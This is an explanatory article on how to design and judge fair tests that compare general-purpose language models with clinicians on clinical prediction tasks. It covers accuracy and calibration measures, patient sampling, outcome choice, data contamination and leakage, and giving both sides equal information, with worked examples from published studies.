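# Comparing general-purpose language models with clinicians on prediction tasks: how to design and judge a fair test

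## What is compared when a language model and a clinician make the same prediction

A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a computer model that developers trained on broad text and that people use by typing requests. Although these models weren't trained for any single clinical task, researchers now regularly compare them with doctors, nurses and medical students on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a patient will die within a month, return to hospital or turn out to have cancer. In a prediction task, a person or model uses the facts available about a patient at one moment to state whether an outcome will occur or whether later evidence will confirm a condition. Diagnosis counts as prediction when a later or independent finding, such as a biopsy, shows whether it was correct. The comparator is whatever the language model is compared with. It is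 usually a group of clinicians, but it can also be a bedside risk score or a trained clinical model, which is a statistical or machine-learning model that researchers fitted to patient data to predict that one outcome.

Prominent journals now publish studies in which AI systems outperform physicians. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April 2026, reported that OpenAI's o1-preview outscored physicians. *Science* published another study in October, in which a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Hospitals and patients will act on such headlines, but ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis*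 (2026) cautioned that success in a structured simulation may not carry over to everyday care.

### One patient, two ways of answering

Suppose a patient arrives in intensive care with bleeding inside the brain. The pupils react to light, the eyes open only in response to pain, the patient makes sounds but no words, and a drug is holding up the blood pressure. Will this patient leave hospital alive? Treatment depends on the answer. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (Stamm, Bader-El-Den and colleagues, 2025) describes such forecasts as essential for planning the next few days once a patient has survived the first 24 hours. A test of the forecast needs a fixed moment and a fixed outcome. Here the moment is arrival in intensive care, so the forecast cannot use a scan taken the next day. The outcome is whether the patient leaves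 hospital alive, which someone later checks in the hospital record.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to estimate the likelihood of death for 435 patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. The prompt, meaning everything sent to the model, contained instructions, a table with 18 findings per patient, and the required answer format, which was one number between 0.00 and 1.00 for each patient.

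A language model produces a risk of "0.85" in the same way as any other text. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The number reflects what the training text contained about brain haemorrhage, and no step in the process ties it to how often patients like this one actually died. The trained clinical model in the same study, by contrast, was a large set of decision trees that the team had earlier fitted to 1,016 patients with known outcomes.

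The model usually selects fragments partly at random, so running the same prompt over all the cases a second time can produce different numbers. Kuo and colleagues tried four prompts and analysed one run of each.

The clinician in a comparison works from a chart or a vignette. A chart is the hospital's own record, with its notes, laboratory values, repetitions and gaps. A vignette is a short description written for the test. In *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* (2025), a study of emergency visits and unplanned admissions, GPT-5 turned 404 patient records into vignettes, and 35 physicians read them. Both formats differ from ordinary practice, where a doctor can look at the patient, listen to their breathing and, if unsure, ask another question or order a scan. A doctor working on paper has to answer from the text, their memory of similar patients and what the textbooks teach.

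A clinician's answer is often a yes or no, while the language model may return a percentage. So even when both predict the same outcome for the same patient at the same moment, they may give different kinds of answer, and the evaluator has to convert these to a common form.

### The measures

Turning a risk into a yes or no requires a cut-off. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a trained clinical model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They applied it to 894 women and counted a risk of 10% or more as a yes.

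| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Risk below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly identifies (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom the test correctly rules it out (296 of 460, or 64%). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct (414 + 296, or 710, of 894, which is 79%).

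Sensitivity and specificity together make up the operating point, which changes with the cut-off. A higher cut-off would clear more of the women with benign tumours but miss more of the malignant ones. The 10% cut-off used for ADNEX reflects a medical judgement that up to nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for each one that a patient with cancer needs. A surgeon who thought nine was too many would choose a higher cut-off and get a different sensitivity and specificity from the same predicted risks.

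Accuracy also depends on how common the outcome is. Of the 435 patients with bleeding in the brain, 349 survived, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone is right 80% of the time but identifies none of the deaths. At a cut-off of 0.5, the language model's accuracy was between 50% and 72%, depending on the prompt. It was less accurate than that rule, but it identified at least 89% of the deaths with every prompt.

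The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a single cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. If two patients who died had risks of 0.80 and 0.40, and three survivors had 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with a survivor. The patient who died has the higher risk in every pair except 0.40 and 0.50, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91, over 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs.

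The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, even though a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then look safe.

Calibration is the agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies, which the AUROC does not measure. If 50 patients each get a risk of 20%, about 10 of them should have the outcome. If 20 do, the stated risk was half of what it should have been. ADNEX ranked the women well by risk but underestimated their risk on average. The 434 malignant tumours were 1.23 times the number expected from its stated risks, which must therefore have added up to only about 353.

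The language model erred in the other direction, giving risks that were much too high. Kuo and colleagues did no formal analysis of calibration and warn against reading the outputs as calibrated risks, but their figures allow a rough check. With the prompt that contained neither solved examples nor instructions to reason step by step, sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5 was 0.965 and specificity was 0.56. That works out at 83 deaths and 154 survivors among the patients with a stated risk of 50% or more. About 35% of them died, when good calibration would require at least half. The model still ranked patients fairly well with that prompt, with an AUROC of 0.87.

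Every one of these figures would come out somewhat differently with other patients, and a confidence interval expresses by how much. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. For a proportion *p* from *n* patients, a simple version is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 80 right answers out of 100, the square root is 0.04 and the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With the 894 women in the ADNEX example, it runs from 77% to 82%. The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of patients, not for how another prompt, another run or another group of doctors would have changed the result.

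### What "the model beat the doctors" could mean

This invented study combines the difficulties of comparing a language model with clinicians. A hospital selects 100 patients, 30 of whom die within 30 days. Five doctors each predict whether every patient will die or survive, and they get 62, 68, 72, 76 and 82 patients right, a mean of 72. A language model, run once with one prompt on the same patients, gets 80 right. The hospital announces that the model beat the doctors.

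The model beat the doctors' average by eight patients. It also beat four of the five individually and lost to the fifth. Two of the doctors scored below the 70 they would have got by predicting survival for everyone, so beating them may not be much of an achievement. The model's score of 80 also doesn't show which patients it got right. It could have identified 24 of the 30 deaths and 56 of the 70 survivors, for a sensitivity of 80%, or 10 deaths and all 70 survivors, for a sensitivity of 33%. In the second case, a ward that relied on the model to find patients in danger would miss 20 of the 30 who died.

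Even if the hospital clarifies that it meant the average number of correct answers, its announcement still conflates three claims of very different scope.

The most modest claim is that this model beat these clinicians on these cases. It only describes what happened, so it needs little more than correct outcomes, the same scoring rule for both sides, and a record of the prompt and the exact model version. Even the version can be hard to record. Kuo and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, which did not display the precise version, so they present their results as observations of GPT-5.3 Instant as it was in March 2026. *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* supports a claim of this kind. The best language models had an AUROC of 0.74, and the pooled physicians had 0.65. Individual physicians ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, though, and three of the 35 did better than the trained clinical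 model, which scored 0.79, and therefore better than every language model in the study.

Most readers will take the announcement to mean that the model would also beat similar clinicians on similar patients. That claim treats the 100 patients and the five doctors as samples, so the evidence has to show that they are representative. If the hospital picked its patients from a file of instructive cases, the result may not hold for its ordinary patients. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) that researchers have to establish a model's accuracy in the populations and settings where it will be used. This is the reason for external validation, which tests a model on patients from another place, period or type of care. The ADNEX figures come from such a test. The developers had used data on 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012,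 and the test used data on 894 women who entered the study between 2015 and 2019. The predicted risks were too low in this later group.

The doctors are also a sample. Individual scores were as far apart as 0.55 and 0.83, and even if part of that spread is luck, a study with five physicians could easily have drawn a weak or a strong group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which is about AI in general rather than medicine, recommends a large sample of people who do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. It proposes sampling a cross-section of educated adults, but the relevant population for a clinical prediction is the clinicians who would otherwise make it. The language model should be sampled too, because one prompt and one run are only one of the many combinations the hospital could have used.

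A bigger lead over clinicians on the test does not show that the model would improve care. Van Calster and colleagues insist that good discrimination and calibration are not grounds for concluding that a model should guide decisions, since neither measure weighs the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a prediction model can even harm patients and still show good discrimination or calibration after its introduction, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a model marks ten patients as almost certain to die. Their doctors believe it and withdraw intensive treatment, and all ten die. All ten predictions are recorded as correct, even if four of these patients would have lived with full treatment.

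Measuring accuracy cannot reveal that error, because the error made the predictions come true. A trial can reveal it by randomly assigning patients or wards to care with or without the model's predictions, then comparing deaths, complications and unnecessary treatments between the two groups. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials in real care. Such a trial compares doctors who have the model with doctors who do not. A model that outscored every doctor on paper could still make no difference, for instance because the doctors ignore it or because nothing they could do would save the patients it identifies. In the invented study, no doctor saw the model's answers and no patient's treatment changed.

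## Choosing the patients and the outcome

Before either side predicts anything, the evaluator has to make four decisions, each of which can change which side does better: which patients to include, when both sides predict, which outcome counts, and who or what determines whether it occurred.

### Consecutive, balanced and enriched samples

A consecutive sample takes every eligible patient in order of arrival, such as everyone who came to one emergency department with chest pain between January and June. It contains the same mix of obvious and doubtful cases that the department's doctors face. A random draw from a complete list of eligible patients works equally well, but *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that such lists are rarely available. Researchers often settle for a convenience sample, meaning whichever patients were easy to get.

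When the outcome is rare, a consecutive sample requires reading many charts. If 5% of patients have the outcome, a doctor must read 1,000 charts to find 50 such patients. Many evaluators therefore build a balanced sample, with equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of doctors reading scans, included all 129 eligible malignant lesions from its study period and 129 benign ones drawn at random, because equal groups give more precise estimates of how readers perform. A balanced sample is one kind of enriched sample, which deliberately includes a higher proportion of some type of patient than the clinic has.

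Balancing a sample so that half the patients have the outcome can change whether the model or the doctors are more accurate. Suppose a language model identifies 90% of the patients who have the outcome and correctly clears 75% of those who don't, while doctors identify 65% and clear 90%. The model is more accurate in the balanced sample, but the doctors are more accurate in a sample where the outcome is rare, even though neither judges any patient differently.

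| Right answers | Balanced: 100 with the outcome, 100 without | Consecutive: 100 with the outcome, 900 without |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90 + 75 = 165 (82.5%) | 90 + 675 = 765 (76.5%) |
| Doctors | 65 + 90 = 155 (77.5%) | 65 + 810 = 875 (87.5%) |

The model is ahead by 5 points in the balanced sample and behind by 11 in the consecutive one. With these numbers, it is ahead only where more than 37.5% of patients have the outcome. Its alarms are also less reliable in the consecutive sample, where 90 of 315 are correct (29%), compared with 90 of 115 (78%) in the balanced sample.

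The AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, but it still depends on which patients, with and without the outcome, are in the sample. According to *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, early studies of a test often use people who definitely have or definitely don't have the condition, whereas ordinary clinics see many more people in between. Nearly all clinicians and models can rank the clear-cut cases, so a sample full of them raises every score and hides differences in ability.

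Enrichment also misleads the people taking the test. A doctor who expects one scan in twenty to show cancer, and isn't told that half of them do, will probably identify too few cancers. The ultrasound researchers told the people reading the scans about the mix for this reason. Enrichment also affects how well calibrated stated risks appear. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Triage Score for Medication-Related Osteonecrosis*, which concerns a jaw complication after tooth extraction, used a sample in which 52.1% of patients had the complication. The score's three risk groups had rates of 21%, 55% and 84%. According to the paper, the rates will be lower in routine patients, so a dentist who gave realistic risks for routine patients would look badly calibrated in that sample.

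The mixture of diseases matters even when nobody has enriched the sample for the outcome. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, when they compared their decision agent, Decision2Care, with four physicians from an earlier study. In Decision2Care, a controller with fixed rules queries a decision model about choices such as which test to order next. The model gives a probability for every listed option and writes no text, and the controller acts on the probabilities. The findings therefore don't carry over directly to a language model that answers a prompt, although a version built on a general-purpose language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, diagnosed about as accurately (87.2% against 86.5%).

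The physicians diagnosed 77.6% of 290 emergency admissions correctly. Decision2Care diagnosed 87.3% of 437 admissions with the same seven diseases correctly, an apparent lead of almost 10 points. But appendicitis, which it almost never missed, made up 34% of its admissions and only 15% of the physicians'. When Bao and colleagues weighted its results to match the physicians' mix of diseases, its accuracy fell to 84.6% and its lead to 7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 13.2).

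### Cases chosen by one contestant's errors

Bao and colleagues also compared Decision2Care with three intensive-care clinicians at predicting death, and here the choice of cases had a larger effect. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as sepsis or bleeding in the brain, and their records came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two widely used research databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Both sides based their predictions on the records available eight hours after the patient reached the emergency department.

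The three clinicians, two board-certified anaesthesiologists and a resident, are co-authors of the paper. They estimated each patient's risk of death within 30 and 90 days without knowing the agent's prediction or the patient's outcome. They could read every available record, a median of 124 per patient, while the agent selected and read about half. The clinicians marked about half of their predictions as unsure.

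Bao and colleagues chose the 72 test cases from the 8,570 entries in the full cohorts. They sorted the entries by disease, database, survival at 90 days and whether the agent's 90-day prediction had been right, then sampled so that its wrong predictions were over-represented. Wrong predictions made up 33 of the 72 cases (46%), compared with 26% in the cohorts. This suits a review of errors, and the clinicians did later review the agent's work on each case. But it makes the comparison of scores unfair to the agent, because the selection fixed its score at 39 of 72 before the clinicians saw any cases. The clinicians' reported sensitivities and specificities imply about 43, 52 and 41 right answers, so all three scored higher than the agent.

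An invented example shows how much of such a gap the selection can create. Forecasters A and B judge the same 1,000 patients, and each gets 800 right. They share 100 mistakes, and each makes another 100 alone. An evaluator draws 50 patients from A's mistakes and 50 from A's correct answers. A scores 50 out of 100. B is right on about 25 of the patients A got wrong and 44 of those A got right, for a score of about 69. The two forecasters are equally accurate on the full set, but they score 19 points apart because the evaluator used only A's answers to pick the patients.

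Weighting can undo this. Each case drawn from A's mistakes stands for 4 of the original patients, and each case drawn from A's correct answers stands for 16. With those weights both forecasters return to 80%. Bao and colleagues weighted their 72 cases in the same way, with these AUROCs before and after:

| | 30 days, raw | 30 days, weighted | 90 days, raw | 90 days, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
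| Decision2Care | 0.707 | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.844 |
| Clinician 1 | 0.720 | 0.927 | 0.655 | 0.867 |
| Clinician 2 | 0.755 | 0.933 | 0.741 | 0.888 |
| Clinician 3 | 0.670 | 0.875 | 0.637 | 0.822 |
| The three clinicians' risks, averaged | 0.727 | 0.923 | 0.696 | 0.883 |

After weighting, the agent and all three clinicians score better, because the patients the agent got wrong were hard for the clinicians too. In 20 of the agent's 33 errors, at least two clinicians were also wrong. The agent's 90-day deficit against the clinicians' average shrinks from 0.068 to 0.039. Clinician 2's 90-day lead over the agent, the only lead whose confidence interval excluded zero in the raw data, is no longer distinguishable from chance. The agent ranked last at 90 days in the raw data, but after weighting it scores higher than one of the three clinicians.

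The correction reduced precision because the weights were so uneven that the 72 cases carried about as much information as 15 equally weighted ones. The interval for the difference in 90-day AUROC (agent minus averaged clinicians) runs from −0.15 to +0.05. The data are compatible with the paper's conclusion that the agent predicted death as well as the clinicians, but also with the clinicians being clearly better.

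Studies of this type have long selected cases by difficulty. A 2014 review of 51 studies of doctors reading medical images, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found that 34 applied selection criteria beyond the disease itself. Of those 34, 11 preselected "difficult" cases, and only 18 stated how they had applied their criteria. A reader needs to know who found the cases difficult, because choosing cases that doctors had misdiagnosed would favour the language model, just as choosing cases by the agent's own errors favoured the clinicians. An evaluator who wants hard cases can avoid both problems by using a criterion that neither side's answers affect, such as age over 80 or several chronic diseases.

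### The moment of prediction

Forecasting generally gets easier as the outcome approaches. For patients in intensive care with bleeding in the brain, Decision2Care's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.68 with one hour of records, 0.79 with two and 0.87 with twelve. A language model that reads twelve hours of notes would have a large advantage over a doctor who made the same forecast on arrival. So the evaluator needs to set one cut-off time for both and check it against when each result became available to staff, because a blood sample taken at 7:50 may have no result until 9:00.

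The rule for including patients must also use only information available when the forecast is made. Bao and colleagues compared the hourly forecasts with standard severity scores that require 24 hours of data, so they included only patients who were still alive and in hospital at 24 hours. This let them test the agent and the scores on the same patients. But it means the first-hour AUROC describes a group that no doctor could have identified in the first hour. It also leaves out the patients who died within 24 hours, for whom an early forecast might have mattered most.

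### Outcomes that doctors help to bring about

Hospital admission is a convenient outcome to predict because every hospital records it, but it reflects a doctor's decision as well as the patient's illness. Whether a patient with chest pain is admitted also depends on how cautious the doctor is, how full the wards are and whether anyone is at home to help. A model that predicts admissions well is predicting what doctors do, which may differ from what patients need.

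Suppose doctors send 60 of 100 emergency patients home, and five of those return critically ill within three days. If the outcome is admission on the first visit, a model that flagged those five for admission makes five errors, while a doctor who would also have sent them home makes none. Clinicians from the same hospital also have an advantage because they know their colleagues' habits. To measure patients' needs rather than doctors' habits, an evaluator could count death, emergency surgery or intensive care within a week, whether the patient was admitted or sent home. Even then, early treatment may prevent the predicted event.

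Doctors can influence even an outcome as clear-cut as death. In intensive care, many deaths follow a decision to limit or withdraw life support. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) describes how this happens with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Most US families choose to continue treatment when doctors see a good chance of recovery, but when doctors see no chance of awakening, most choose withdrawal and the patient dies. The doctors' forecast can therefore be self-fulfilling, as a prediction model's can.

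In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often patients who died might otherwise have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre, 1,431 died after withdrawal of life support, from organ failure or after another arrest, so nobody could observe how far they would have recovered with full treatment. Three or four specialists from a group of 38 reviewed each case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive had life support continued. In 913 of these cases (64%), at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more.

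That figure is less alarming than it sounds. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases, and all of them put it below 1% in 518. The specialists also knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. Still, they disagreed about whether the chance reached 1% in almost half the cases, and all 1,431 deaths appear the same way in the record.

An evaluator could count every death after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment as a poor outcome, but that rewards pessimism. A doctor who considered the patient hopeless is scored as right, and a model that correctly saw a chance of recovery is scored as wrong. Excluding these patients makes the remaining group unrepresentative, and nobody knows who will be in that group when the predictions are made. Elmer and colleagues note that some researchers have worked in places where law or custom rules out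 withdrawal, though even there doctors may treat less intensively when they expect a bad result.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the specialists' estimates to test what ordinary scoring misses. In their version of the cohort, 1,429 of 2,497 patients had no observable outcome, so ordinary scoring could use only the remaining 1,068. They trained one neural network only on those 1,068 and a second that also learned to match the specialists' estimates for the other 1,429. On the patients with known outcomes, the two networks had almost identical AUROCs, 0.882 and 0.884.

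For the other 1,429 patients, the first network's predicted chances of recovery differed from the specialists' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second network's by 5. The second network came closer partly because it gave low chances to nearly everyone, including patients who did recover, so its probabilities for the patients with known outcomes were much worse. The AUROC reflected neither difference. Specialists' estimates are opinions and can't show which network was right about the patients with unknown outcomes, but a language model and doctors could also get equal scores while disagreeing this much. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups of patients separately, which would also work for a comparison with clinicians.

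### A recorded outcome or a panel's rating

Whether a patient died within 90 days does not depend on how long the forecaster's answer was. Many comparisons have no such outcome to check. Instead, a panel of experts rates each side's written answers to a case.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 51 Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes that nurses had written from their own practice. Six family physicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 in 11 areas without being told its source. The models scored clearly higher in most areas. For agreement with guidelines, the clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. For including everything critical, the clinicians averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68.

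The median clinician answer was 100 words long, written by hand and then transcribed, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer has room for more possible diagnoses, tests and warnings, which earn higher scores in several of the 11 areas. The instructions also differed. The researchers told the clinicians to answer as if advising a nurse, which allowed them to skip what a nurse already knows, and told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare and draw on local guidelines. Mwaniki and colleagues say that the two tasks weren't meant to be equivalent, and that length and structure may have revealed who wrote each answer.

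Length can't fully explain the models' higher ratings. The raters found about as little irrelevant material in the long answers as in the short ones, and the researchers had already discarded 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers from the larger pool, which should have helped the clinicians. More than half of the clinicians also had less than a year's experience. The models may well have known more, but the raters often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Such figures come out low when nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, as the models' did. The researchers also didn't follow the patients to see which advice would have served them better.

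*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of design, and neither study is a test of prediction. The researchers selected 60 cases from 349. Five senior experts rated the answers and gave leading general-purpose models higher scores than 60 practising physicians. The models' advantage was largest in areas that included medical advice and treatment principles, where a fuller answer can easily look like a better one.

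Panels are still useful when the record is ambiguous. It is safer if the panel uses all the later evidence to decide what was wrong with the patient before it sees the model's or the clinicians' answers. The rule for judging whether an answer matches the panel's diagnosis also needs to be set in advance. Bao and colleagues counted 144 answers as wrong in patients with an inflamed gallbladder, but 103 of these named gallstones without inflammation. Many of those 103 would have counted as correct under a more lenient rule.

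### Contamination and leakage

Contamination means that test cases or their answers were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer, which makes its score a poor guide to how it would handle a new patient. The risk is especially high with published case reports, because they usually give the diagnosis a few paragraphs after the symptoms, and developers train language models on large amounts of published text. The Microsoft system reported in *Science* to have outscored general physicians was tested partly on published case records.

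Models may also have memorised text from public hospital databases. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to access MIMIC, but *EarlyDx* (2026), which used MIMIC to test emergency diagnosis, notes that text derived from it circulates widely. To check for memorised text, *EarlyDx* cut radiology reports in half and asked each model to continue them. It compared the continuation with the real second half and, as a control, with a randomly chosen report, since radiologists reuse many stock phrases.

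Both proprietary models reproduced a few sequences of ten tokens (words or parts of words) from the real reports and none from the control. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could still be a stock phrase. *EarlyDx* therefore concludes that it can neither establish memorisation nor rule out earlier exposure. Finding no matches would not have ruled out earlier exposure either, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

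A more reliable check is to use cases that appeared after the model's training data ended. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested GPT-4o and a Llama model, whose training data ended in October and December 2023, on three sets of patient data published between January 2024 and March 2025. The training data for a model built in 2026 may include all three sets, so each new model needs newer cases. If the outcome is death within 90 days, the evaluator has to wait at least three months for the answers. Evaluators can instead use records that have never left the hospital, as Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) did in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* to back up their results on a public cancer cohort.

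Leakage occurs when the text of a case contains information that gives away the outcome and that nobody would have when the prediction is needed. It can spoil a test even on brand-new patients. A common source is the discharge summary, which a doctor writes once the diagnosis is known. A "presenting history" copied from it may mention the surgery that followed. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits patient simulators and case construction for this problem, using MIMIC-IV records.

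For their diagnostic test, Bao and colleagues excluded 325 of 873 admissions because the patient history revealed the diagnosis. They also masked disease names in the radiology reports and withheld the triage nurse's note of the main complaint, which can include a diagnosis made at another hospital. In 164 of the final 546 admissions, the history still described part of the emergency department visit, which the physicians in the earlier study had mostly not been told about. Among admissions without such passages, Decision2Care's accuracy was still 84.6%, but the interval for its 7-point lead widened to include zero because there were fewer cases.

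Removing cases also changes the sample. Patients who arrive with a diagnosis already in their history are part of emergency work, and the results of a test that excludes them apply only to the other patients. Masking the words that reveal the diagnosis lets the test include these patients, provided someone checks the masked text for other clues.

A decision to limit care is harder to classify. If a doctor writes a do-not-resuscitate order six hours after arrival, anyone predicting at eight hours can legitimately use it, so it isn't leakage. But the order reveals what the treating doctors expect, and it may contribute to the patient's death. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their mortality predictions may partly reflect such decisions. An evaluator can score the model and the clinicians twice, once with these orders in the chart and once without, to see how much the accuracy of each depends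 on them.

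## Giving the model and the clinicians the same information and tools

After choosing the patients and the outcome, the evaluator decides what information and tools the model and the clinicians may each use. Two standards are defensible, each suited to a different question.

In the first kind of test, the language model and the clinicians read the same text, can ask for the same extra findings, and have the same reference works or none. If the model wins, it predicted better than these clinicians from this information. That doesn't show it would predict better on a ward, where doctors have other information.

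Under the second standard, each side works in its normal conditions. The doctor makes a forecast after the morning round, having seen the patient, talked to the nurse and looked up whatever seemed useful. The model is given the chart as it stands at that hour. If the model wins, its forecast was better than the one the hospital relies on now. This test can't show why one side won. For example, a doctor may win because the patient looked grey and sweaty and nobody recorded it. But a hospital deciding whether to use the model only needs to know which forecast was better. Both sides still have to answer the same question about the same outcome, for the same patients at the same moment.

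A study is flawed if it limits one side to written case information while the other works normally, or if it gives both sides the same information and then presents the result as a finding about everyday practice.

### Doctors with and without their books

In a *Science* study, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference works, and physicians with textbooks and internet search diagnosed 36%. In October 2026, Reuters wrote that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, put it at up to 3.7 times as accurate, a ratio based on the physicians without reference works.

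*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which turned 304 consecutive teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient, for example a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with fever and failing lungs. The doctor or AI system can ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. MAI-DxO is a language model prompted to play a panel of five doctors. For instance, one keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis and a third monitors the cost.

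Twenty-one generalist doctors from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, used the same Gatekeeper through a chat window. Their accuracy averaged 19.9%, and the best doctor reached 41%. MAI-DxO reached 85.5% at its most accurate setting. The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases and MAI-DxO on all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

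Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from search engines, language models and all other online sources. The original cases are online, so a search could have found the answer, and some search engines add AI-written summaries. The table compares the results under this ban with those from 2026.

| What the doctors could consult | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside sources (2025) | 19.9% | 85.5% | 66 points |
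| No reference works (2026) | 22% | 83% | 61 points |
| Textbooks and internet search (2026) | 36% | 83% | 47 points |

In the 2026 figures, doctors with references scored 14 points higher, which narrows the gap by a little under a quarter. Measured from the 2025 result, the gap shrank by 19 points. Working without references therefore accounts for only a minor part of the system's lead. The 14-point difference is uncertain, though. If different doctors worked under the two conditions, some of it may come from differences between the doctors. Doctors with internet access could also have found the published case, which is the problem that led to the ban, and any who did would have raised the 36%.

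The 2025 rules treated both sides alike, since the system could not search either. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of medical text, while doctors are used to looking things up. Testing both without references is a legitimate way to measure their unaided ability, which is what Nori and colleagues wanted to know about the doctors. However, a patient who reads that doctors get one case in five right will think this describes doctors at work. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test had taken away textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and real-time feedback, which they regard as core resources of modern practice. Nori and colleagues concede much of this, and add that generalists might have referred such cases to specialists.

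Textbooks and search restore only part of what Carvalho and colleagues listed. According to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the doctors in 2026 still worked alone, and the study included neither the specialists nor the teams that usually handle cases this hard. A hospital team might close much or very little of the remaining 47-point gap.

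Even when both sides have equal rights to order tests, one may order far more of them. In 2025, OpenAI's o3, with a simple prompt and no panel, got 78.6% of cases right at an average cost of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. Extra tests can't be the main explanation for o3's accuracy, because a cheaper setting of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for about $2,400 per case. A study that lets both sides order tests should therefore report what each side ordered along with its accuracy.

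The 2026 study also used admissions through US emergency departments, where the reported figures were 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians, a gap of 33 points. Bao and colleagues identify these admissions as encounters from the restricted MIMIC-IV database, so a web search would not find a published write-up of the case.

### The record, the examination and the right to ask for more

A 2026 study of an agent called MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) came closer to giving the model and the physicians the same information and tools on everyday emergencies. MIRA questions a simulated patient and orders tests and treatments in a virtual hospital record. Four board-certified physicians worked up 290 emergency admissions, drawn at random from a larger set, and got 225 right (77.6%, 95% confidence interval 72% to 82%). Bao and colleagues compared their own agent with this physician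 score. According to Bao and colleagues, MIRA was at least as good as a physician given the same information.

The physicians scored 78% on the MIRA admissions, far above the 20% to 36% that generalists scored on the journal's cases, mostly because the cases were so different. The MIRA admissions involved seven conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia, while the journal chooses hard, instructive cases. A model can therefore have a very large lead over physicians on the journal's cases and only a small one on ordinary emergencies.

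The model and the clinicians must have the same information and tools when they make their predictions. Comparing a new model with clinicians' earlier scores, as Bao and colleagues did, risks giving the model information that the clinicians never had and can't go back and read.

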